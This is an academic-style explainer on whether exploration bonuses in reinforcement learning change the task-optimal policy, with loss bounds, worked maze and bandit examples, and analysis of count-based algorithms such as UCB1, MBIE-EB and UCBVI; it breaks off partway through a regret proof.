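# Whether exploration bonuses leave the converged policy optimal for the task

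## What is an exploration bonus, and what counts as an optimal final policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that designers add for reaching situations that are new or surprising to the agent. Designers use it because many tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent acting at random would never find one. The agent then trains on the sum of the task reward and the bonus, but the designers care only about the task reward. Whether training still produces the best policy for the task depends on how the bonus changes over time and on how one defines the final policy.

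### A maze with one reward

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

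Suppose an agent must get through a maze of twenty rooms in a row, where each room is a state with two doors that look alike. One door leads to the next room, and the other ends the attempt. The correct door varies from room to room. In the twentieth room, the correct door is the exit, and going through it gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the maze. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

The value function V of a policy π gives the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows π:

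$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \,\big|\, s_0=s\,\big]$$

The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. A star marks the highest value that any policy can reach. In room 20, V* is 1, because the exit is one step away. In room 19 it is 0.99, and in room 1 it is 0.99^19, about 0.826. Q* for a good door equals V* for its room, and Q* for a bad door is 0. A policy that always picks the door with the highest Q* is task-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected discounted task reward. Here there is exactly one such policy, which picks the good door in each of the twenty rooms.

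Finding those doors is the hard part. A common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with one estimate of Q* for every room and door. After each step, it moves the entry for the room and door just used towards the reward received plus γ times the best entry for the next room. Yuan (2022) notes in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the table converges to the true values only if the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. Picking doors at random satisfies that condition in the long run, but a random attempt reaches the exit only about once in a million tries (1 in 2 to the power of 20), and a table that starts at zero stays at zero until the first success.

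The task reward can steer an agent away from the best policy, which is worse than giving it no guidance. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) uses DeepSea, a test grid with N rows and N columns. The agent drops one row per step and must move right every time to collect a reward of 1 at the bottom, but each move right reduces its reward by 0.01/N. Until the agent first reaches the goal, all its evidence favours moving left, which earns 0, while the best policy earns 0.99. The largest grid in the experiments had 30 rows, which random moves solve about once in a billion attempts.

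Designers sometimes put a small reward in every room to guide the agent. But Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that designing good guiding rewards takes expert knowledge and much tuning, and that bad ones often produce unintended behaviour. A reward given only for reaching the goal is trivial to specify.

### Paying the agent to look around

An exploration bonus is a term b, added to the task reward r, that depends on how unfamiliar a situation is. The agent trains on the combined reward r + βb, where the weight β sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward.

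In the maze, the agent now receives a bonus the first time it reaches room 2. This raises its estimate for the door that led there, so it returns and tries the doors beyond. Suppose it always heads for the furthest room it has reached and takes a door it has not yet tried. It then wastes at most one attempt on each bad door and gets out of the maze by attempt 21. The method is appealing because it takes 21 attempts instead of a million.

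The three main families of bonuses are based on counts, pseudo-counts and prediction errors. When a problem is small enough to keep a separate entry for every state and action (a tabular problem), the algorithm can count visits exactly and shrink the bonus as the count grows. In large problems, observations such as camera images hardly ever repeat, so algorithms can use pseudo-counts instead. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a pseudo-count as an effective number of occurrences, inferred from how a predictor's probability for an observation changes after seeing it again. Prediction-error bonuses reward the agent in proportion to the error of a learned predictor. In random network distillation (RND), for example, the predictor is trained to match the output of a fixed random network, and its error is high on inputs it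 has rarely seen.

Potential-based shaping also adds a reward, but the reward must have the form γφ(s') − φ(s), where the potential φ assigns a number to each state and s' is the state that follows s. Adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged in every MDP, but the three families of bonus have no such general guarantee.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximizing r + βb can be read as a relaxed version of a constrained problem, in which the agent earns as much task reward as possible while collecting at least a set amount of bonus. If the best policy for the task already collects that much bonus, the constraint doesn't reduce the task reward. Otherwise, the solution must sacrifice some task reward to meet it. They therefore warn that a bonus which persists may pull the trained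 policy away from the optimum.

### Three questions about the outcome

"Does the bonus spoil the final policy?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- **(a)** Does a policy that maximises the combined reward also maximise the task reward?
- **(b)** Does the learning algorithm converge to a task-optimal policy?
- **(c)** How much task reward does the agent earn after a finite amount of training?

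Question (a) is about a reward function and its maximum, not a learning algorithm. Question (b) is about what an algorithm does with unlimited experience, and (c) is about what it has achieved when the budget runs out. Viteri and colleagues make the same distinction when they study the maximisers of various bonuses: "objective optimality is not a claim about its training performance".

In the maze, (c) can fail while the other two hold, even without a bonus. When β is zero, the combined reward is the task reward, so the policy that maximises it is task-optimal. Q-learning that picks doors at random, with suitably shrinking step sizes, converges to that policy. Yet after 100,000 attempts, about nine agents in ten would still not have found the exit and would score zero.

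Neural network agents can settle on a poor policy even when the best policy under the modified reward is still the best one for the task. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained six network designs, five with a memory and one without, on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In one version they also added a penalty of 1/128 for every step off the path. They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. That is not quite right, since an agent that has not yet found the path has to fall a few times to find it, but the penalties for a dozen falls add up to less than a tenth of the goal reward, so giving up is hardly the best policy. All six designs gave up anyway, with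 a success rate of 0.00. Over the last 80% of training, the median episode had no falls and ran to the 128-step limit, with the agent moving among squares it had already found to be safe.

The extra term there was a penalty, so it illustrates the point about (a) and (b) only by analogy. Another of their tasks illustrates it with real bonuses. The agent receives ten symbols on a fixed schedule and has to reproduce them in reverse, and the first wrong symbol ends the episode. Both bonuses depend on what the agent observes, which its actions cannot change except by ending the episode early. Neither bonus is ever negative, so each can only add to the incentive to answer correctly, and the best policy is the same at any β. One of the designs, RetNet, still had a success rate of 0.00 after ten million steps, with either bonus or with none, while two older designs reached about 0.9. Training was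 finite, but nothing suggests that RetNet was approaching the best policy. The reward did not cause this failure, which Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute to a known weakness of such networks at copying.

A learner that weighs the benefits and downsides of exploring perfectly can still settle permanently on a policy that is not task-optimal, so a "no" to question (b) does not always indicate a defect in the learner. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating yields a guaranteed reward of 21. The caterpillar loses 5 by going to look at a nearby bush, which has better food one time in ten. If it discounts the future steeply enough, it maximizes its expected reward by never looking, even though this means spending its life on the worse plant whenever the bush is better.

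In the reverse case, the bonus changes the optimal policy but is still worth having. Suppose the twentieth room of the maze has a third door, which opens on an empty side chamber with no other way out. b is 1 whenever the agent enters a room or the chamber for the first time in an attempt, and the record of visits resets before each new attempt, so the bonus never fades. (Whether the agent has already been in the chamber is then part of the state.) In room 20 the agent can leave at once and collect 1, or it can step into the chamber, collect β, and leave two steps later for a reward discounted to 0.9801. The detour gives the higher combined return when β exceeds 0.0199. At β = 0.03, the weight that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, the policy that maximises the combined reward visits the chamber in every attempt, and its task return falls from 0.826 to 0.810.

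So the answer to (a) is no. But the same bonus pays 0.03 at every good door the moment the agent goes through it, and an agent that tries both doors wherever it is in doubt will be out of the maze within a few dozen attempts. With a budget of a thousand attempts, the choice is between a policy that is 2% short of the best and, almost certainly, no exit at all. (The loss is this small only because the chamber pays once per attempt.)

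Something similar happened on the invisible path, where adding either of two bonuses to the version that penalized falls raised the success rates of RetNet and another design, GatedDeltaNet, from 0.00 to between 0.55 and 0.59. E3B rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, and NovelD rewards moving from familiar observations to less familiar ones. Neither bonus has the potential-based form, so no theorem guarantees that they preserve the optimal policy, but success rates still rose. The bonus didn't need to be larger than the penalty. NovelD's bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty for a fall and E3B's was 2.6 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with both. Recovery was far from complete, and two of the other designs with a memory got no higher than 0.17.

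### A reward that changes while the agent learns

The chamber bonus is a fixed function of the state, which makes question (a) easy to state. Most exploration bonuses change during training, because a visit count goes up with every visit and a predictor's weights change with every training step. Such a bonus depends on the whole history of training, and Lidayan and colleagues point out that the combined reward is then generally not a valid MDP reward. "The optimal policy for r + βb" therefore doesn't refer to a single policy unless we specify a point in training.

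Suppose a room has two empty side chambers, and the agent has visited the left one 10 times and the right one 12 times. A count-based bonus is larger on the left, but after three more visits there it is larger on the right, and the larger bonus keeps switching sides in this way. No fixed rule such as "go left" stays best, and the agent cannot see the visit counts that determine the bonus. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare this to a task whose rewards differ between odd and even time steps. The best behaviour in that task is to alternate, but a policy that depends only on the state cannot do this if the state doesn't include the time step. The bonus turns the MDP into a partially observable one, which may not have an optimal policy that depends only on the current observation.

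Their remedy is to include the tallies, or a summary of them, in the state the agent sees. The reward is then a fixed function again, but the set of states is much larger. This makes the combined reward easier to optimise, but it does not make the resulting policy optimal for the task, because the agent is now optimising a way of exploring.

Morere and Ramos also observe that a bonus for reaching a new area persists in the agent's Q estimates after the area stops being new, so agents explore too much and may get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states. They therefore keep separate value functions for the task and for exploration, and add them only when the agent chooses an action. Setting the exploration function's weight to zero immediately gives the task policy. Schäfer and colleagues instead train two policies. The first trains on the combined reward and gathers data, and the second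 uses those data to train on the task reward alone. Question (a) does not arise for the second policy, which is the one they intend to use, because it never trains on the bonus, but question (b) still applies. They found training unstable in several tasks, and suspected that the two policies had become too different for data from the first to be useful in training the second.

For a single policy that trains on the sum, there are two reasonable ways to make question (a) precise. One is to freeze the bonus at some moment and ask which policy maximises the frozen sum, though the answer may be different later. The other is to let experience grow without limit and ask what is left of b. If b shrinks to zero everywhere, the combined reward tends to the task reward, and the remaining question is whether the learner adapts quickly enough as the bonus shrinks. If some of b remains, it is a persistent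 bonus, which the agent always optimises along with the task reward, and the policy that maximises the sum may never stop visiting the empty chamber.

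## When does a bonus that never fades change which policy is best?

Once a persistent bonus stops changing, it is a fixed function b(s, a) of the state and action. Question (a) then becomes a comparison of two reward functions, r and r + βb, on the same MDP, and simple algebra can make the warning from Caron and colleagues about such bonuses exact.

### The most a lasting bonus can cost

Write V^π for the task value of policy π from the start state, and B^π for the discounted bonus it collects, before weighting. Under the combined reward, π is worth V^π + βB^π. Let π* be a task-optimal policy and π_β a policy that maximises the combined reward. By definition π_β does at least as well as π* on the combined reward:

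$$V^{\pi_\beta}+\beta B^{\pi_\beta}\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}+\beta B^{\pi^*}$$

Rearranging gives the task value that π_β can lose:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi_\beta}\;\le\;\beta\,\big(B^{\pi_\beta}-B^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\;\frac{\beta\,(b_{\max}-b_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

The last step holds because no policy can collect more than b_max or less than b_min at any step, and a payment of x at every step is worth x/(1 − γ) in total. (If episodes can end, every step after the end counts as a bonus of zero, so the range from b_min to b_max has to include zero.)

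Halving β halves the worst-case bound. A longer horizon raises it, because a lasting bonus accumulates over more steps. The bound at γ = 0.99 is ten times the bound at γ = 0.9. *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (2020) gives a bound of the same form for policies that maximise a reward plus a regularising term, with the term's weight multiplied by a constant and divided by 1 − γ.

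The bound can be tight. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 stands between two one-way doors. The first leads to a job that gives a task reward of 1 at every step and no bonus. The second leads to a room with a screen of random static, which gives no task reward but a bonus of 0.5 at every step, forever. Rewards and bonuses start with the step through the door. The job is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the room is worth 0.5β/(1 − 0.9) = 5β.

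| β | Job, combined value | Noisy room, combined value | Best choice | Task value lost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | job | 0 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 9.5 | job | 0 | 9.5 |
| 2.2 | 10 | 11 | noisy room | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | noisy room | 10 | 20 |

The agent's choice changes at β = 2, where the two doors tie and the bound is exactly 10. The agent loses no task value below that weight and all 10 units above it. Some surprise-based bonuses do keep rewarding noise like this. Viteri and colleagues prove that for two of them, at any discount factor below 1, every optimal policy keeps a display of random digits running, even though the agent knows the digits' probabilities from the start.

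Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, illustrate the same conflict with a map on which every location is still novel. The task rewards are at the top, but the agent can increase the combined total by going along a corridor at the bottom. They correctly write that maximising the combined total doesn't guarantee a policy that maximises task reward. They also use a ≠ sign to state that the policies maximising the two are unequal, which is too strong as a general statement because the policies coincide at β = 1.9 in the noisy-room example.

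### A weight small enough to be safe

A bonus can therefore last forever and still leave the best policy alone. In any finite MDP there is a range of weights for which this is certain. A deterministic stationary policy picks one fixed action in each state, and a finite MDP has only finitely many of them. Rank them by task value, and let Δ be the gap between the best value and the next-best one. (If all the values are equal, there is nothing to lose.) Some policy of this kind maximises the combined reward, because b is fixed, and the bound limits how far its task value can fall. If that limit is below Δ, the policy cannot be even one rung down the ranking, so it is task-optimal. The condition is

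$$\beta\;<\;\frac{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)}{b_{\max}-b_{\min}}$$

A stochastic policy that maximises the combined reward is also safe, because it can only mix deterministic policies that maximise it too.

The condition is exact for the noisy room, where Δ is 10 and it gives β < 2, but it is usually much too cautious. In the maze with the side chamber, the best policy was worth 0.826 and the one that visits the chamber 0.810, so Δ is about 0.0164 and the condition requires β below 0.00016. The choice of policy flips at 0.0199, about 120 times higher. The bound is so low because it allows for a bonus of 1 at every step forever, while the chamber gives its bonus only once per attempt. With the bonus the detour actually collects, 0.826 after discounting, the middle expression in the inequality gives exactly 0.0199.

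A more serious problem is that nobody knows Δ in advance, because computing it requires the value of the best policy, which the agent was supposed to learn. Δ also tends to be tiny in large problems, because they often allow policies that are almost as good as the best one. Having many policies doesn't by itself make Δ small. The original maze has about a million, but each is worth either 0.826 or 0. If the agent can waste a single step on its way through n rooms, however, the loss is only γ^(n−1)(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 0.0083 for twenty rooms and 0.00000044 for a thousand, and the condition then multiplies it by another 0.01.

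The weights that people use are far outside this range. In the invisible-path task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, γ is 0.995 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so wasting one step reduces the return by at most 0.005. For a bonus with a range of 1, the guarantee would require β < 0.000025. The smallest weight they tried was 0.003, and RetNet's success rate rose from 0.300 at that weight to 0.475 at 0.03. The general bound cannot rule out that the bonus changed the optimum at those weights, although this doesn't show that it did. A weight small enough to satisfy the bound might be too small to help.

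They did use a similar calculation for another purpose, to design an extra reward that is useless but harmless. The agent earns ε = 0.1/128 whenever it re-enters a tile it has already visited. Earning ε at every step forever would be worth ε/(1 − γ), or about 0.156, well below the 1 for reaching the goal. Delaying the goal doesn't help either, because when the agent is just short of it, each step of delay loses 0.005 and earns less than 0.001. The best policy is therefore still to head for the goal. But with the extra reward and no exploration bonus, the five designs with a memory ended with success rates of 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 without the extra reward.

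The likely reason is that the extra reward kept the best policy in first place but changed the order of the others. Shuffling over known tiles for all 128 steps earns about 0.07, more than an agent early in training earns on average by reaching the goal in one episode out of fifteen. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that preserving the order of all policies may be prudent, because practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best one. But the damage depends on the task, as the useless reward caused no comparable collapse in a second task, where the agent has to remember an object and the same calculation gives 0.118.

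The safe range also disappears with a common kind of bonus that rewards the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's own choices. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the new optimal policy may not be optimal for the original reward. The loss bound still applies, with the largest possible entropy in place of b_max. The gap argument fails because entropy depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on the action taken. The best policy for reward plus bonus is then random, and the values of random policies form a continuum with no gap below the top. If the agent between the two doors gets an entropy bonus with weight 1 and no bonus for static, its best policy picks the worthless room about once in 22,000 times. The average loss is only 0.00045, but it stays above zero however small the weight is made.

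### Bonuses that are harmless at any weight

π_β loses no task return, however large β is, if some task-optimal policy collects as much bonus as any policy can. The middle expression in the inequality is β times the difference between the bonus π_β collects and the bonus π* collects. Taking π* to be that task-optimal policy makes the difference at most zero.

A bonus proportional to the task reward meets this condition because it only rescales r. A bonus that is the same everywhere also meets it in a task that never ends, because it adds βb/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. A bonus placed along the best route can also meet it, provided no policy can collect more by circling back.

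A bonus that only breaks ties between equally good policies is also harmless. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the goal and the bonus favours the left one. The agent then always goes left and earns as much task reward as before. The proofs in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) allow for this case by using the largest bonus that any task-optimal policy can earn as their benchmark. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that no two policies perform equally well except in a set of environments of measure zero, so the best policy in a randomly drawn environment is almost certainly unique. Ties are more likely in tasks that people design. For example, an empty grid with a goal in the corner has many shortest routes.

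Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for two reward functions to have the same set of optimal policies. For the combined reward, it requires a function Ψ that assigns a number to each state such that, for every state and action,

$$r(s,a)+\beta\,b(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(s')\big]\;\le\;\Psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal for the task. Ψ is then the value function of the combined reward, and the equality clause makes the best actions the same under both rewards. Checking this takes a full solution of the task, so it is no easier to apply than the gap condition. It is also stricter than designers need. The tie-breaking bonus fails it, because going right is optimal for the task and no longer optimal for the sum, although the agent loses nothing by going left.

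### A constant bonus and the end of the episode

A constant bonus stops being harmless when the agent can choose when the episode ends. Suppose the maze with the side chamber, again with γ = 0.99, gives a constant bonus of c at every step instead of a bonus for new rooms, where c includes the bonus weight. In room 20, the agent can leave, which earns 1 + c and ends the episode, or walk back and forth between the room and the chamber forever, which earns c/(1 − 0.99) = 100c. Walking back and forth is better when c exceeds 1/99, or about 0.0101. The agent then never leaves and loses all of the task return, compared with 2% under the bonus for new rooms.

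The loss bound already covers this case. The bonus is c at every step until the episode ends and 0 afterward, so b_max − b_min is c, not zero.

A flat penalty per step has the opposite effect. In the original maze, a wrong door ends the attempt after one step, while the full route takes twenty. If the penalty is more than about 0.048, the best policy for the combined reward is to take the wrong door in the first room.

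One could repair the constant bonus by giving the agent c/(1 − γ) on its last step instead of the usual c, to make up for the bonus it loses by finishing. Every policy then again collects the same total bonus from the start state, and the bonus becomes an instance of potential-based shaping. Skalse and colleagues include the same correction in their definition of shaping by requiring the potential to be zero at terminal states.

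### Does it help if the bonus depends only on the state?

Malomgré and Simoens (2025) argue in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* that a bonus that depends only on the state, not the action, cannot change the set of optimal policies. Their own bonus rewards an agent for being in states that resemble those in recordings of an expert. They measure the resemblance with autoencoders, networks trained to compress and reconstruct their inputs, which reconstruct expert-like states with little error. If the argument were correct, it would apply to many exploration bonuses, since a bonus for novel observations often depends only on the state.

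The proof in their appendix splits a policy's combined value into a task part and a bonus part, as above, and correctly writes the difference between two policies as the difference in task value plus the difference in bonus value. It then concludes that the bonus part "does not affect the relative ordering of policies" because it depends only on which states the policy visits. But different policies can visit different states and so earn different bonuses, and the argument works only if the bonus part is the same for every policy.

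A bonus that depends only on the state can change which policy is best, as an example with two states shows. In state A the task reward is 1 and the bonus is 0, and in state B the task reward is 0 and the bonus is 1. From either state the agent can stay or move to the other. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the bonus weight β be 2, and start the agent in A. If it stays there, its return is 10 under both the task reward and the combined reward. If it moves to B and stays, its task return is only 1, but its combined return is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The best policy for the combined reward therefore gives up 9 of the 10 available units of task return.

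Malomgré and Simoens give a counterexample on the page after their proof. An agent starts at one end of a row of six states, with a bonus of 1 in each of the first three and in the last. The last state also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The optimal policy for the combined reward is to stay among the early states, though they warn that the agent may get stuck there and present this as a pitfall of learning from immediate bonuses. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in their experiments, moving back and forth between the first two states gives a discounted return of 100, while walking to the end gives 13.4. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 9.2.

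Their experiments also suggest that the bonus changes which policies are optimal. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents pretrained from the expert's states and then trained only on the bonus reached expert-level performance. The bonus could guide them because it ranks some policies above others. With no task reward, every policy is optimal for the task, so a bonus that left the optimal policies unchanged would have to make every policy optimal too, and training on it alone would have nothing to improve.

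The paper's main text makes the more defensible claim that the optimal solution stays the same if the bonus decays to zero. This is true of the reward that remains after the decay, whether or not the bonus depends only on the state, because any bounded bonus whose weight shrinks to zero eventually falls below the threshold set by Δ.

For the stronger claim they cite *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which shows nearly the opposite. Apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only addition that is safe without further assumptions about the MDP. The mistake may have arisen because the potential φ depends only on the state, but the reward the agent receives is γφ(s') − φ(s), not φ(s). The theorem doesn't rule out safe weights for other bonuses when the gap Δ is known, because it concerns rewards that must be safe in every MDP,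 and a known Δ is a further assumption about one particular MDP.

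## Why do visit-count bonuses stop mattering in small problems?

A bonus that shrinks to zero eventually becomes safe, even if Δ is unknown. In tabular problems, the usual bonus shrinks in step with the agent's uncertainty. It comes from the principle of optimism, under which the agent acts on value estimates that are deliberately high where data are scarce. Trying an action with a high estimate either confirms that the action is good or produces the data that bring the estimate down.

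### Two slot machines

The simplest case has one state and several actions, like a row of slot machines. Researchers call it a bandit problem and call the actions arms. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule named UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". After trying every arm once, the agent always pulls the arm with the highest value of

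$$\bar{x}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where x̄ is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t is the number of rounds played. The square root is the exploration bonus.

The bonus takes its form from Hoeffding's inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an average of n samples falls below the true mean by at least a is at most e^(−2na²). With the bonus in place of a, this bound becomes 1/t⁴, so an arm's average plus its bonus is almost never below the arm's true mean.

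Suppose two arms have means of 0.55 and 0.45. Each pull of an arm lowers its bonus, so the agent ends up keeping the two totals nearly level. If the averages are close to the true means, the number of pulls n of the worse arm solves

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}=0.1+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{t-n}}$$

After a million rounds, 2 ln t is 27.6 and the solution to the balance equation is about 2,494 pulls of the worse arm. The bonus is then 0.105 for the worse arm and 0.005 for the better one, which offsets the 0.1 difference in their average rewards. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) prove in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* that with normally distributed rewards, the actual counts stay close to the solution of an equation of this kind.

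| Rounds | Pulls of the worse arm | Share of all pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 249 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 877 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 1,732 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,494 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4,128 | 0.0004% |

The agent never stops trying the worse arm, because ln t keeps growing and slowly raises the bonus of any arm the agent neglects. But it tries that arm increasingly rarely, about once every 3,400 rounds by around the millionth round. By then the regret, meaning the total task reward lost compared with following a task-optimal policy from the start, is about 249 out of a possible 550,000.

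Auer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. They bound the expected number of pulls of the worse arm by 8 ln t/Δ² plus a small constant, where Δ is the difference between the means. Here the bound is about 11,000. Their proof allows for the worse arm's average being too high by a full bonus, so the bonus has to fall to half the difference, which takes four times as many pulls as falling to the difference itself.

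For comparison, an agent that picks an arm at random in one round out of a hundred will pull the worse arm in at least 0.5% of rounds, no matter how long it runs. Over a billion rounds, it pulls the worse arm at least five million times, compared with about 4,000 times for UCB1.

### From arms to states

In an MDP, an action also affects what the agent can earn later, so the optimistic estimate has to cover the whole future. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with an algorithm called MBIE-EB. The agent records how often each action in each state led to each next state, and what it earned. From these records it builds an estimated model with average rewards r̂ and transition frequencies T̂, and solves

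$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q̃. It maximises the combined reward r + βb, with b = 1/√n, but does so by planning in the estimated model.

Each visit to a state and action gives the agent one sample of r + γV*(s'), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The average of n such samples has a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many visits halve it. The bonus uses a square root so that it shrinks at the same rate. If it shrank faster, it could fall below the error while the estimate was still too low, and if it shrank more slowly, it would keep attracting visits the agent no longer needed.

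β has to be large because the samples include future value. With rewards between 0 and 1, r + γV*(s') can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and Strehl and Littman set

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAm/\delta)}{2}}$$

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and m is the maximum number of visits the agent uses for each state-action pair. The formula includes the logarithm because the bonus has to be large enough for every pair at every visit count at once.

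Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization*, contrast this with bandits, where the bonus only has to cover errors in the immediate reward. Suppose a door always gives a reward of 0 and is equally likely to lead to an empty room or to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, the good room is worth 100 and the door 49.5. An agent has a one in sixteen chance of landing in the empty room on all four of its first attempts, and it would then estimate that the door is worth nothing. Its estimate of the door's immediate reward would still be correct. A bonus of at most 1 could not lift the door above another action worth 10, but a bonus on the scale of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, could.

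Strehl and Littman prove a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent acts more than ε worse than optimally on a number of steps that is at most, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

This upper bound is finite and does not depend on how long the agent runs, but with twenty states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 8 × 10¹⁷. The best lower bound cited in the paper is 40,000 for the same problem, so the formula is a poor guide to how long learning takes.

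The version of MBIE-EB that Strehl and Littman analyse has a persistent bonus, because the agent ignores all data after the first m visits to a state-action pair and the bonus stops shrinking at β/√m. Their proof requires β/(√m(1 − γ)) to be at most ε/4. By the general loss bound for persistent bonuses, this is the most that a lasting bonus between 0 and β/√m can reduce the policy's value. For the same twenty-state problem with δ = 0.05, this requirement alone means m must be about three trillion, with β at about 425. Strehl and Littman introduced the limit on visits mainly for the proof, and found that the algorithm did better in experiments when m was very large or infinite.

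### Recomputing the bonus in every episode

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to tasks made up of episodes of H steps, without discounting. Their algorithm, UCBVI, stands for "upper confidence bound value iteration". Before each episode the agent works backwards from the last step to the first, and gives every state and action the estimated reward, plus the estimated value of what follows, plus a bonus of

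$$\frac{7HL}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{5HSAT}{\delta}$$

where T is the total number of steps. H takes the place of 1/(1 − γ), because an episode can earn at most H. The agent also never lets an estimate rise above its value in the previous episode.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the method as adding a new bonus to the rewards in each episode. The agent recalculates every estimate from the current counts, so it never has to unlearn an old bonus. The bonus therefore corrects for missing data without giving the agent a second goal.

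In the maze with the side chamber, a bonus of β in every attempt made the detour worth taking forever at any β above 0.0199. If we instead make the bonus β/√n on the n-th visit ever made, and ignore all other bonuses, the detour eventually stops being worthwhile. At β = 0.03, the first three bonuses are 0.03, 0.021 and 0.017. The third is below the threshold, so the agent has reason to make the detour only twice. At β = 3, it has reason to make it about 22,700 times. The number of worthwhile detours grows roughly in proportion to β², but it is finite for any finite β.

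Dividing by √n isn't enough if the numerator grows just as fast. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies bonuses of the form

$$4H^{1.5}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAHK)+\mu K^{\alpha}}{n}}$$

where K is the planned number of episodes, and μ and α are settings with α between 0 and 1. The logarithm barely grows with K. But at α = 1 the bonus never falls below 4H^1.5√μ within the K episodes, because the agent can take an action at a given step at most once per episode, so n cannot exceed K.

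Azar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of UCBVI is of order H√(SAT), up to logarithms, once T is large enough. In *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) corrected the minimum T to order H²S³A, which is H times the published figure. A second version of the algorithm replaces the worst-case range H with the observed variance of next-state values, which reduces the regret to order √(HSAT). This matches the known lower bound when T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) achieved the best possible rate for every number of episodes.

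### Why the losses add up slowly

The proof for UCBVI has three steps, and the proofs for other optimistic methods follow the same outline.

The first part of the argument is that the agent's estimates are almost certainly at least as high as the true optimal values. No reward remains after the last step of an episode, so the estimate there is exact. If the estimates for step h + 1 are high enough, the estimated value of an action at step h is at least what the estimated model would give using the true optimal values. Only sampling error can make that figure too low, and the bonus covers it. The estimates for step h are therefore high enough too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a lemma that holds for all states, actions and steps at once with high probability.

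The second step bounds the loss in an episode by the bonuses the agent meets. Let V_k be the agent's optimistic estimate before episode k, and π_k the policy it follows. Since V_k is at least V*,

$$V^*-V^{\pi_k}\;\le\;V_k-V^{\pi_k}\;\lesssim\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s_h,a_h)}}\right]$$

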